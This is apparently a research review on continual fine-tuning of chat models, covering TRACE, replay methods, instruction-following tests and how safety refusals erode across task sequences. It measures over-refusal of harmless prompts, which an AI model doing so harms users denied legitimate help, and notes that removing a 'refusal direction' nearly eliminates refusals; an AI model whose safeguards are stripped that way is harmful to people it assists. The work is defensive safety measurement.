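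Ten examples are too few to reteach a skill that originally took thousands, so if training on them restores the score, the model must have kept most of the skill. Real forgetting is the loss that remains once the model answers in the right format again. Llama-2-7B-Chat's FOMC accuracy was 0.735 just after training on the task and 0.609 at the end of the sequence. That gap of about 13 points is a better estimate of lost skill than the 66-point drop after ScienceQA, though even some of the 13 points may be due to format.

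"Spurious" forgetting can still cause harm. TRACE's Chinese task tells the model to output A, B or C, so a model that adds an explanation has failed to follow an instruction. A human reader would hardly mind, but software that expects a single letter may break. A chat model that complies with every harmful request is dangerous to release, even if a few examples would repair it.

### What a dozen replayed answers can do

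*On-Policy Replay* shows the same collapse in a newer model, and shows that replaying a few of the model's own answers prevents it. Chen and colleagues choose which answers to replay by ranking them with each task's own metric. At the smallest setting, 1%, they add only 50 answers in total to the next round of training, split about equally among the earlier tasks. Four tasks come before ScienceQA, so about a dozen of the 50 are FOMC answers.

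This table shows Qwen2.5-7B's FOMC score at four points in the sequence:

| Method | Before ScienceQA | After ScienceQA | One task later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 33.7 | 0.0 | 65.8 | 28.4 |
| Replay of the original answers | 69.3 | 65.5 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| Replay of the model's best answers | 66.7 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 72.7 |

Replaying a dozen FOMC answers and a dozen from the Chinese task, which also asks for a bare letter, kept the score above 60. That fits Zheng and colleagues' account well. Without replay, the drops on the seven earlier tasks add up to about 79 points, 45 of them from FOMC, so more than half of what looks like general forgetting in the model's average comes from one task with one-letter answers.

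The advantage of replaying the model's own answers over the original ones is less certain. Chen and colleagues report that using the model's own answers cut Qwen2.5-7B's forgetting by 46%, from a backward transfer of −4.3 to −2.3, but their detailed scores give −3.7 and −3.0, a cut of about 20%. The printed averages for overall performance are 62.6 with the original answers and 65.5 with the model's own, but the eight task scores behind them average 65.5 and 66.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the printed gain of 3.6 points falls to about 0.9 when recalculated from the task scores. For Qwen3-8B, the gain is about two points by either calculation.

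Replaying a model's own answers helps only if the answers are good. At the 10% setting, Chen and colleagues measured backward transfer of −0.7 when they replayed the highest-scoring answers, −1.4 with the original answers, and −3.5 with the lowest-scoring ones. They also tried replaying the answers in which the model was most confident, which requires no answer key. This worked nearly as well overall but did worse on one arithmetic task, where the model was often confident and wrong.

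They compared these methods with self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from a copy of itself. At 1% replay, self-distillation gave the least forgetting for Qwen2.5-7B, with a backward transfer of −1.0. But the model had little to forget about summarizing council meetings because it had barely learned the task, scoring 27.8 compared with 59.7 under ordinary replay.

### Constraints that a program can check

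Chen and colleagues tested models only on TRACE's eight tasks, so their results can't show whether a model still follows instructions it hasn't seen before. Two public tests, IFEval and FollowBench, measure this more directly than TRACE's pairwise preference comparisons.

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as rules about punctuation, letter case or the language of the reply. It scores each model separately and without a judge model, so subtracting the starting model's score from the trained model's shows how much the score changed. It can also show which rules a model breaks. It doesn't measure quality, so a meaningless reply in lowercase passes a rule that asks for lowercase.

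FollowBench puts several layers of constraints on a single request. Its original protocol scores five levels of difficulty separately, which shows how many requirements a model can meet at once. In a pairwise comparison, a model that misses one of five requirements may still win because its answer reads better.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used both tests on seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model in a single round rather than on a sequence of tasks, with one pass over 60,000 instructions with answers, half of them on law or medicine and the rest general. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), alone and after the instruction training. DPO trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

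The results are relative changes from the starting model, so a 10% fall could mean a drop from 80 to 72. After instruction training on the legal data, instruction following fell by 13.5% for the Llama models, 2.1% for Qwen and 2.9% for Gemma. The models mostly still followed simple constraints on punctuation, letter case and language. Adding DPO reduced the Llama models' loss to 1.7%. Some of the loss was therefore easy to reverse, as in the FOMC case, although DPO used 126,000 pairs, compared with ten examples in that case.

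In the Gemma results, instruction following barely changed, but replies became much less wordy (−39.3%) and covered less of what a good answer should include (−18.5%). A program that checks constraints would find little wrong with these models, but a judge asked to pick the more helpful answer might well prefer the starting model most of the time. TRACE's high loss rates could reflect shorter, thinner answers as well as ignored instructions, and its published results are not enough to distinguish the two.

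Thede and colleagues also give some reason to doubt TRACE's warning about LoRA. In their experiments, models with smaller LoRA adapters forgot less across the whole set of tests, but also learned less about law. This result is an average over many abilities, so it doesn't show whether the models kept more of their ability to follow instructions. But TRACE's LoRA runs had deteriorated badly by the end of the sequence, scoring zero on several tasks, and the same breakdown probably harmed instruction following.

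Training on general instructions didn't reliably preserve instruction following either. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with the same amount of general instruction data, instruction following got slightly worse, but adherence to output formats improved.

### Thomson, at 397 billion parameters

Most of these experiments use small models. The *Thomson* report covers one of the largest open models, Qwen3.5-397B, which a team led by the information company Thomson Reuters trained further for legal, tax and news work. The work went through several stages, with no fixed series of tasks to score for backward transfer:

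1. The team first changed how the model answers politically contested questions. They edited its weights and then used DPO. They call the result Snowdon.
2. They trained on 200 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text, about a third each of company documents, synthetic text written from those documents, and general material meant to preserve old abilities. Then they averaged the new weights with the earlier ones, which restored much of the general ability that this training had cost.
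3. They finished with two rounds of DPO and two of reinforcement learning.

Chen, Parker and colleagues left out a separate stage of ordinary instruction training because they found it quickly erodes a model's general abilities, even with a broad mix of data. They tracked those abilities throughout with the tests in CapTrack.

| Test | Starting model | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 91.4 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
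| Instruction following overall | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |

In the first two rows, IFEval fell by 1.5 points between the starting model and Thomson, but the overall score for instruction following, which combines IFEval with FollowBench, rose by 5.8. The IFEval drop amounts to about eight prompts and could easily be due to chance. If the overall score is a plain average of the two, FollowBench must have risen from about 80 to 93.

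That large a gain calls for some caution. Chen, Parker and colleagues had a judge model give each reply a single compliance rating instead of using FollowBench's five levels. They did this on a subset of 500 examples that they had also used to monitor the model during development. The smaller Thomson model, with 35 billion parameters, went through a similar process and hardly changed on either measure. Its IFEval score went from 91.1 to 91.0, and its overall score from 85.6 to 86.1. The safest reading is that the training did no clear harm to instruction following at either size. That is still a much better result than TRACE's, and the process included replay, weight averaging and repeated testing.

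The team also tested safety, and the results varied by training stage. Training that changed the model's political answers improved its instruction following slightly but lowered its safety score under adversarial testing by 17 points. Anyone using instruction following as a rough guide to safety would have missed the drop. Later training recovered most of the loss. The first DPO round may explain the recovery, because its data for restoring weakened abilities included safety examples, but the published scores don't isolate that round's effect.

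The robustness tests measure, for example, whether a model sticks to authoritative information when a user pushes it not to, and whether it notices that a legal question lacks essential facts. Thomson remained 6.4 points below its starting model on these tests and 2.5 points below it on adversarial testing. The average for safety and values nonetheless rose from 71.4 to 83.6, because political neutrality improved by 46 points.

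## TRACE's safety test and its finding of little change

TRACE tests safety separately from instruction following. The trained models lost most of the helpfulness comparisons with their starting models but tied most of the harm comparisons. Wang and colleagues concluded that training on general tasks has little effect on the safety of a model's answers. Their evidence is 178 prompts about one kind of harm, scored by a method that counts very different outcomes as ties.

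### How the test works

The prompts come from CoNa, an expert-annotated set of 178 instructions that ask for hateful speech. Wang and colleagues gave them to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat after training on all eight tasks, and compared the answers with those of the original models. They chose their five models partly to see how well different developers' safety training holds up, but they report no safety results for the two Vicuna models or the Baichuan model.

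GPT-4 compared the two answers to each prompt, following instructions printed in the paper's last appendix. It had to consider any negative impact on the user and on society, disregard the length and order of the answers, and then choose the less harmful answer or declare the two equally harmful. As in the helpfulness test, it judged each pair in both orders and explained its choice. It did not have to decide whether either answer was harmful in itself or whether either model had refused.

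Wang and colleagues don't explain what they did when the two verdicts on a pair disagreed. A common rule counts such pairs as ties, which would raise the tie rate. They report that most pairs were ties, but give the exact shares only in a chart for the 13B model. Their discussion of reasoning-augmented training has "safety" in its heading, but its results cover only instruction following.

### What a tie can hide

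In a made-up example, the starting model refuses all 178 prompts, while the trained model refuses 170 and complies with 8. GPT-4 prefers the starting model in those 8 pairs and calls the rest ties, so the tie rate is 95.5%. This fits the description "most answers were ties", even though the attack success rate has risen from 0 to 4.5%, or about one hateful request in 22.

The tie rate alone can't distinguish a harmless round of training from one that does serious damage. If harmful replies to the CoNa prompts became as common as Qi and colleagues found after training Llama 2 on Alpaca (about 16%), about 84% of the pairs could still be ties.

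A tie can also mean that both answers are bad. If a starting model complies with 60 of the hateful prompts, a third of the total, and the trained model complies just as badly with the same 60, all 60 pairs count as ties. This is probably rare with the Llama 2 chat models, which refuse readily, but it would matter more for a starting model with weaker safety training.

The bigger worry for TRACE is a model trained so heavily on short answers that it replies "B" to a request for a hateful post. GPT-4 would probably rate the comparison a tie, even though the model hasn't refused. A little more training on ordinary conversation might restore its full-length answers but not its refusals.

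Even a perfect result would leave some uncertainty. If a model complies with a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 178 independent prompts is

$$(1-p)^{178}$$

This equals 5% when p is about 1.7%. So a model with no failures in the test could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Over a million such requests, that would be up to about 17,000 harmful replies. The limit applies only to requests like those in CoNa, so it doesn't bound how often the model would help with malware or weapons.

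### The Safety Delta as defined and as measured

TRACE defines the Safety Delta in the same way as its other two deltas, as an average change from the starting model. What Wang and colleagues measured is narrower:

| | As defined | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Several safety test sets | One set, on hateful speech |
| Score | Each model's own safety score, subtracted | Which of two answers GPT-4 found less harmful |
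| Timing | After any task in the sequence | After the eighth task |

The timing of the safety test matters because scores can collapse partway through TRACE and then recover, as they did on the central bank task. Refusal rates might also drop and recover, and a test at the end would miss the drop. A developer who releases the model after every update would then have exposed users to an unsafe version.

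Wang and colleagues could have followed their own definition more closely with the same number of GPT-4 calls. Judging 178 pairs of answers in both orders takes 356 calls, and so does scoring each answer from the starting model and the trained model separately as harmful or not. Separate scoring would have given an attack success rate for each model, and so a true Safety Delta for this one test set. Testing after each of the eight tasks would take 1,602 calls with separate scoring, compared with 2,848 for pairs in both orders.

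### Sculpting Subspaces

One later paper reports the wins, ties and losses as numbers. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE with a method that updates all the weights but restricts the direction of each update. Before each task, they break every weight matrix W into its singular directions, which rank the patterns in the matrix by strength. They assume that the strongest directions hold what the model already knows and that the weakest are mostly spare capacity. During training, they remove the part of each update that lies along the protected directions:

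$$\nabla W_{\text{proj}} = \nabla W - U_h U_h^{\top}\,\nabla W\,V_h V_h^{\top}$$

Here ∇W is the update that ordinary training would make, and U_h and V_h hold the protected directions. In one of the two preferred settings, a layer of average importance keeps the strongest 80% of its directions. The method needs no safety examples. It should preserve refusals if they depend on the strong directions, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

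The table gives their results against the starting model, in percent:

| Training method | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Safety: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 10 / 18 / 72 | 0 / 88 / 12 |
| LoRA | 3 / 4 / 94 | 0 / 86 / 14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 14 / 34 / 53 | 0 / 98 / 2 |
| Restricted updates (their method) | 24 / 56 / 20 | 18 / 78 / 4 |

Most safety comparisons are ties in every row, but losses range from 2% to 14%, or about 4 to 25 worse answers out of 178 prompts. The full fine-tuning results fit TRACE's finding of little change well, and much better than the replay and LoRA results do.

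Replay's result is surprising because replay was the best method for TRACE's own tasks. It lost 12% of the time, compared with 2% for full fine-tuning, and that gap is too large to put down to chance. TRACE's version of replay adds general instructions with helpful answers, so the gap fits Qi and colleagues' suggestion that training a model to be helpful makes it less willing to refuse. But LoRA lost slightly more often without such data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

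The LoRA row also shows that a tie on safety may mean little. That model lost 94% of the helpfulness comparisons and tied 86% of the safety comparisons. Some of those ties probably came from useless answers that GPT-4 found no more harmful than a refusal.

Nayak and colleagues say that their method preserves safety better than the baselines. The claim depends on the 18% of comparisons that their model won. Their model did no better than full fine-tuning on losses, losing 4% of comparisons against 2%, a gap of about three or four prompts that could easily be chance. The wins are hard to explain, because Llama 2's chat models refuse nearly all plainly hateful requests, which leaves almost no room to be less harmful, and none of the three baselines won any comparisons. GPT-4 may have preferred the wording of some refusals. If so, the wins are weak evidence about safety, since a more tactful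 refusal doesn't make up for writing a hateful post in response to another prompt.

The baseline rows may also come from earlier work. Every baseline in the paper's accuracy table for TRACE matches a number that Wang and colleagues had already published. The safety table lists replay, LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same order as the caption of TRACE's safety chart, which covers the 13B model. If Nayak and colleagues took the rows from that chart, they compared their 7B model with 13B baselines judged at a different time, which might explain why only their own method has any wins. The helpfulness figures, however, don't match TRACE's instruction-following table. They show replay losing 72% of comparisons, while TRACE reports 55%.

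### Errors in the accuracy comparison

The accuracy table has a clearer fault. It gives full fine-tuning an overall performance of 23.0 and a backward transfer of −8.3, but these numbers belong to different experiments:

| Source of the figures | Overall performance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 500 examples per task | 23.0 | −19 |
| TRACE, 5,000 examples per task | 48.7 | −8.3 |
| Baseline row in *Sculpting Subspaces* | 23.0 | −8.3 |

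Nayak and colleagues report an overall performance of 48.4 for their method, which appears to be more than double the baseline. They also say they copied TRACE's dataset configuration, which normally means 5,000 examples per task. Compared with TRACE's run at that size, their method performs about as well as full fine-tuning. But they made only one pass over each task, so the closest match may be a one-pass run in TRACE's appendix, which reached 43.8. Their gain would then be 4.6 points, which is respectable but much smaller than the 25-point gap in their table.

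Wang and colleagues omit the minus sign from some of their backward transfer figures, including 6.2 for O-LoRA, a method that keeps each task's LoRA update at right angles to the earlier ones. Nayak and colleagues list this figure as positive, which would mean that old tasks improved. But Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured 8.05 points of forgetting for O-LoRA on the same starting model, and Zhang and colleagues list its backward transfer as −7.16.

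The backward transfer of 7.1 that Nayak and colleagues report for their own method may also be missing its minus sign. The final scores allow a rough check if we assume that the model scored about 40 on the German task, as nearly every model in TRACE does. If backward transfer was +7.1, the model averaged only about 42 on the other seven tasks just after learning each one. If it was −7.1, the average was about 57, close to the 58 that full fine-tuning reached in TRACE. The negative value looks more likely, although restricted updates could also explain the lower average by slowing the learning of each task.

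None of this changes the safety percentages, but it is a reason to be careful with the paper's claim of near-negligible forgetting. Another reason is that the model's score on GSM8K, the math test, fell from 26.1 to 7.7.

### Using the tasks and leaving out the safety test

Other papers use TRACE's tasks without reporting safety. Liang and Li, for example, give each new task its own LoRA addition and a *gate*, a small network that uses the input to set the addition's strength between 0 and 1. They constrain each new gate to stay near 0 on inputs from earlier tasks, so that learning a new task interferes less with what the model learned before. On TRACE, adding gates to O-LoRA raised overall performance from 41.0 to 48.1 and cut forgetting from 8.05 points to 0.99.

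They also tested what they call general abilities "such as instruction-following", but the six tests are the same ones TRACE uses for knowledge, reasoning and reading. None of them measures instruction following or safety.

The omission matters especially for this method, which would preserve almost all of the starting model's refusals if its gates stayed shut on harmful requests. But the constraint covers only inputs that resemble earlier tasks in the sequence, and a request for hateful speech resembles none of them. The best version's scores on general tests changed, with GSM8K falling from 26.5 to 21.3, so the gates do open on some unfamiliar inputs. Running the 178 CoNa prompts would have been an easy first test of whether they also open on harmful requests.

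Zhang and colleagues also omit safety, and for more methods. Their main table ranks 14 methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat by accuracy and forgetting alone. It shows which method best preserves skills such as classifying central bank statements, but not which one leaves the model safe to release. Their own method stores 200 examples per task, all from TRACE's tasks, so it does not directly protect refusals.

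### The case for a cheap test

These omissions are the best argument for a test as small as TRACE's, because a rough safety figure in every paper would be more useful than a thorough one in a few. Nearly any research group could afford the test, since a few hundred calls to a judge model cost very little compared with fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters.

A small test can also catch a large failure. If a model complied with 5% of hateful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 178 prompts would be about one in ten thousand. Comparing each answer with the starting model's also helps because both models face the same prompts, so an unusually hard or easy set affects them equally. The judge can also detect that an answer has become somewhat worse, which a count of harmful replies may miss.

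On this evidence, TRACE's finding is probably right in the limited sense that full fine-tuning on its eight tasks did not make the Llama 2 chat models comply with hateful requests on a large scale. Fine-tuning on Alpaca did more damage, as one would expect if training for helpfulness harms safety more than forgetting does. But useless answers could also produce the ties in TRACE's test, so the test can't establish that explanation.

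Most of the weaknesses are easy to fix. Researchers could publish the losses along with the ties, and sort the trained model's answers into refusals, harmful answers and useless ones. One person could read all 178 answers in an afternoon. The narrow choice of prompts takes more work to fix, but a later retest of models trained on TRACE's tasks uses HarmBench, which covers many more kinds of harm.

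## Harmful and harmless requests after training on TRACE tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two newer chat models on three of TRACE's tasks and counted harmful answers after each task. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests, which TRACE does not test. Harmful answers became much more common, and the models stopped refusing most of the harmless requests they had refused before.

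### Three tasks in six orders

The starting models are Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any further training, Mistral gives harmful answers to 52.1% of harmful requests and refuses 13.0% of a set of hard harmless ones. Llama 3 gives harmful answers to 5.8% of the harmful requests but refuses 72.4% of the hard harmless ones.

The three tasks are Python completion (Py150), simplifying German news (20Minuten) and science questions (ScienceQA). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained each model on them in all six possible orders, using LoRA with three passes over 5,000 examples per task. After each task, they merged the LoRA adapter into the model's weights and started a new one.

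After every task, the models responded to 240 HarmBench requests, which excluded the copyright requests. The requests contain no tricks to get around a refusal, and HarmBench's classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. At the end of each sequence, the models also responded to 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 from OR-Bench's hard subset, and a second classifier, WildGuard, judged whether they had refused.

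The results depend a good deal on the hard prompts. To make them, Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model write toxic prompts and turn each one into five harmless prompts that chatbots might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless. The hard subset contains approved prompts that several of the largest or newest models refused, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep others from discovering one's assets.

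Some of these refusals may be correct, so an over-refusal rate of zero on the hard subset is not quite ideal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset contains, and strong models are especially likely to refuse these harmful prompts.

### The last task matters most

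The attack success rate was higher at the end of each of the 12 sequences than at the start. On average, it rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3. The table shows the rate, in percent, after each task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral (52.1 at start) | Llama 3 (5.8 at start) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| German, code, science | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
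| Code, science, German | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| Science, code, German | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |
| German, science, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
| Science, German, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |

Llama 3's final rate ranges from 19.6% to 52.1%, although every sequence used the same 15,000 examples. Both models ended worst when the science questions came last. Llama 3's rate averaged 47.7% in that case, compared with 10.4% right after training on the science questions when they came first. With 240 prompts, chance can move a single rate by about six points either way, far less than that gap.

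Training on ScienceQA raised attack success wherever it came in the sequence. Training on the Python task raised it when that task came first but lowered it, on both models, when it came last. Shorter replies may explain the drop, since training on code seems unlikely to have restored the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The Python task teaches a model to reply with a single line, and a model that does the same with other requests will write fewer harmful answers because it writes less of anything. ScienceQA teaches it to answer a question and explain why, which is closer to how a model would comply with a harmful request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this explanation, but others could test it on the model replies they released.

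The attack success rate sometimes peaked partway through a sequence of tasks, so TRACE's single test at the end would not have detected the peak. In one task order, Mistral's rate was 72.9% after the second task, then fell to 57.9% after the third.

Task order matters in other experiments too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B after four tasks in two orders. When training examples were picked at random, the final attack success rate was 7.8% in one order and 15.5% in the other. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, did worse than random selection in the first order (15.5%) and better in the second (12.8%). A ranking of methods based on one task order may therefore not hold in another.

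Training in several rounds can make a model easier to attack even when every round uses the same kind of task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three rounds, and attack success rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama 3. Training on the same amount of code in a single round raised it by 7.1 points for Mistral and 24.6 for Llama 3. Splitting the training may therefore have made it more harmful for Mistral, perhaps because the learning rate returns to its peak at the start of each round, but the comparison relies on one run of each kind.

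Qi and colleagues offered forgetting and training for helpfulness as two explanations for weaker refusals. The code results favor forgetting, because completing Python files is very unlike giving helpful answers to everyday requests, yet one round of training on it raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 5.8% to 30.4%. The results don't rule out the other explanation, since the training data contained thousands of prompts and no refusals.

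### Worse judgment, or fewer refusals of everything?

Llama 3's refusal rate on hard harmless prompts fell from 72.4% to an average of 12.3% over the six task orders, and Mistral's fell from 13.0% to 4.0%. On XSTest, both models started at 4.8%, and their rates fell to 4.1% and 2.7%, respectively.

A model that refuses less often, whatever the request, would produce both the drop in refusals of harmless prompts and the rise in harmful replies on HarmBench. The HarmBench result alone therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten what is harmful. Fewer refusals of harmless prompts may be an improvement, but the test doesn't check whether the new replies are useful.

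Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two possibilities. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

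Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. c measures the model's overall tendency not to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of both kinds of request.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't calculate these numbers, but they report enough to estimate them roughly. They used WildGuard to detect refusals of both 60 toxic prompts from OR-Bench and the hard harmless ones. The rates after training are averages over the three orders, out of six, that have both measurements.

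| Model | Toxic prompts refused | Hard harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 97% | 72.4% | 1.29 | −1.24 |
| Llama 3, after | 64% | 11.1% | 1.58 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, before | 72% | 13.0% | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| Mistral, after | 15% | 3.9% | 0.73 | 1.40 |

Llama 3 shows no sign of having become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its d′ rose slightly, though with only 60 toxic prompts the change could easily be chance. Its c rose by about 1.7, which means it became much less likely to refuse requests of either kind.

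Mistral also became less ready to refuse, and its d′ fell by more than half, though the size of that fall is doubtful. Before training, WildGuard classified Mistral's replies to 72% of the 60 toxic prompts as refusals, but HarmBench's classifier rated 43.1% of its replies to a larger set of 320 prompts as harmful. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so either the 60 prompts are unusual or some replies count as both refusals and harmful answers, such as a warning followed by the dangerous instructions. If every reply that the HarmBench classifier rated harmless counts as a refusal, Mistral's d′ falls only from 1.30 to 1.05, and Llama 3's still rises, from 1.14 to 1.73.

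Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern when they changed a model's system prompt (the instructions it receives before the user's request) but not its weights. Across 13 models, the instructions mostly changed how readily the models refused, with smaller and less consistent effects on d′. The average c was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering. Training on TRACE's tasks changed c by more than four times as much, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts.

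If the main problem is that the model has become less ready to refuse, that may be fairly easy to reverse, but reversing it will also bring back refusals of harmless requests.

### Two ways to replay safety examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried to prevent the damage by mixing 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. The safety examples consist of 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They kept only prompts that the starting model already handled correctly.

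A stored example can train the model in two ways. *Experience replay* trains the model to write the stored answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. *Dark experience replay* instead trains the model to match the starting model's output scores. At every position in a reply, a language model gives each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The stored scores show which option scored highest in the starting model and the scores of all the alternatives.

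Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues introduced this second method for image classifiers in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020). They argued that scores carry more information than labels. The label on a handwritten 2 is just "2", but the scores can also show that it looks somewhat like a 3. Their version stores scores from different points in training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues later adapted the method in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) to preserve language models' refusals during a single round of fine-tuning.

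Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two signals with one loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(X),Y\big) + \beta\,\text{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Z_r\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy (CE) error on the new task's prompts X and correct answers Y. This error is large when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. The second term is the same error on the stored prompts X_r and their answers Y_r. The third term is the mean squared difference between the model's current scores on the stored examples and the starting model's scores, Z_r.

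Setting β to 1 and α to 0 gives experience replay, and the reverse gives dark experience replay. Setting both to 1 combines the two methods, which Buzzega and colleagues call DER++, and setting both to 0 gives no protection. The table shows the final results in percent, averaged over three orders.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: hard harmless refused | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: hard harmless refused |
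|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Starting model's scores | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on supplied answers almost eliminated harmful replies, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Over-refusal also rose on the easier harmless prompts in XSTest, from 4.8% to 28.0% for Mistral and from 4.8% to 24.9% for Llama 3.

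The same rough calculation gives this version of Mistral a d′ of about 1.9, close to the starting model's 1.7, but a c of −1.4, compared with the starting model's 0.3. It seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests about as well as the starting model did. Nearly all of its large improvement on HarmBench comes from refusing more requests of both kinds.

Training each model to match its starting version's scores kept both models close to their original behavior, as intended. Whether that counts as success depends on the starting model. Mistral already gave harmful answers to nearly half of harmful requests, and this training preserved that behavior. Llama 3 kept its low attack success rate but also continued to refuse about three-quarters of the hard harmless prompts.

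The combination suits Llama 3 best of the three if harmful answers are the main concern. It had nearly the lowest attack success rate and did not increase refusals of the hard prompts, although XSTest refusals doubled to 10.5%. The combination also made task order nearly irrelevant to final attack success, which ranged over all six orders from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama 3.

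The scores on the new tasks don't reflect any of these differences. Mistral's average score for Python completion rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. A developer who watched only that score could not tell a model with 1% attack success from one with 70%.

### What the stored examples may teach

The rise in over-refusal may come partly from the choice of examples. The 350 harmful requests are stated plainly, while the 150 harmless ones are written to look like attacks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes prompts of the second kind, from the same public collection, as harmless requests that use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical framings.

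A model could fit these 500 examples without learning anything about harm, by refusing plain questions on sensitive subjects and answering elaborate ones. Such a model would do very well on HarmBench's plain requests and badly on OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are also plain questions on sensitive subjects. The results fit that pattern but don't prove that the model learned this shortcut. A test with elaborately disguised harmful requests would help, because a model that had learned the shortcut should fail it.

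Changing the mix to equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples helped somewhat. With both replay signals, Mistral's refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another, but attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. XSTest refusals hardly changed.

Harmless examples that better match the harmful ones might help more than a larger number of examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that share features with harmful ones. Adding harmless examples built around those features reduced these refusals far more than adding general instructions from Alpaca. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could test this by storing harmless questions that are as plain as their harmful ones.

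The trade-off also appears with SafeLoRA, which alters the finished LoRA updates to keep them in line with the weight changes from the model's original instruction and safety training. For Llama 3, SafeLoRA cut attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals of the hard harmless prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. For Mistral, the same setting left attack success slightly higher than with no protection. A stricter setting, tested with a single task order, lowered Mistral's attack success from 77.5% to 50.4%.

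### The refusal direction

If safety training left a recognizable mark inside a model, a developer could check that mark after each update without collecting thousands of replies. One candidate is the *refusal direction*, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts:

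$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful}}\mathbf{x} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmless}}\mathbf{x}$$

In that study, removing this one direction from a model's activations nearly eliminated its refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 112 prompts of each kind to extract the direction from each model, then measured its cosine similarity to the starting model's direction. A similarity of 1 means the direction has not turned.

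| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: attack success | Llama 3: similarity | Llama 3: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Starting model's scores | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Mistral, the direction turned by almost the same amount in the most harmful model and the least harmful one. In the last two rows, the direction barely moved in either model, yet one was more than six times as likely as the other to give a harmful answer. The similarity score shows that something about the model has changed, but not whether it became safer.

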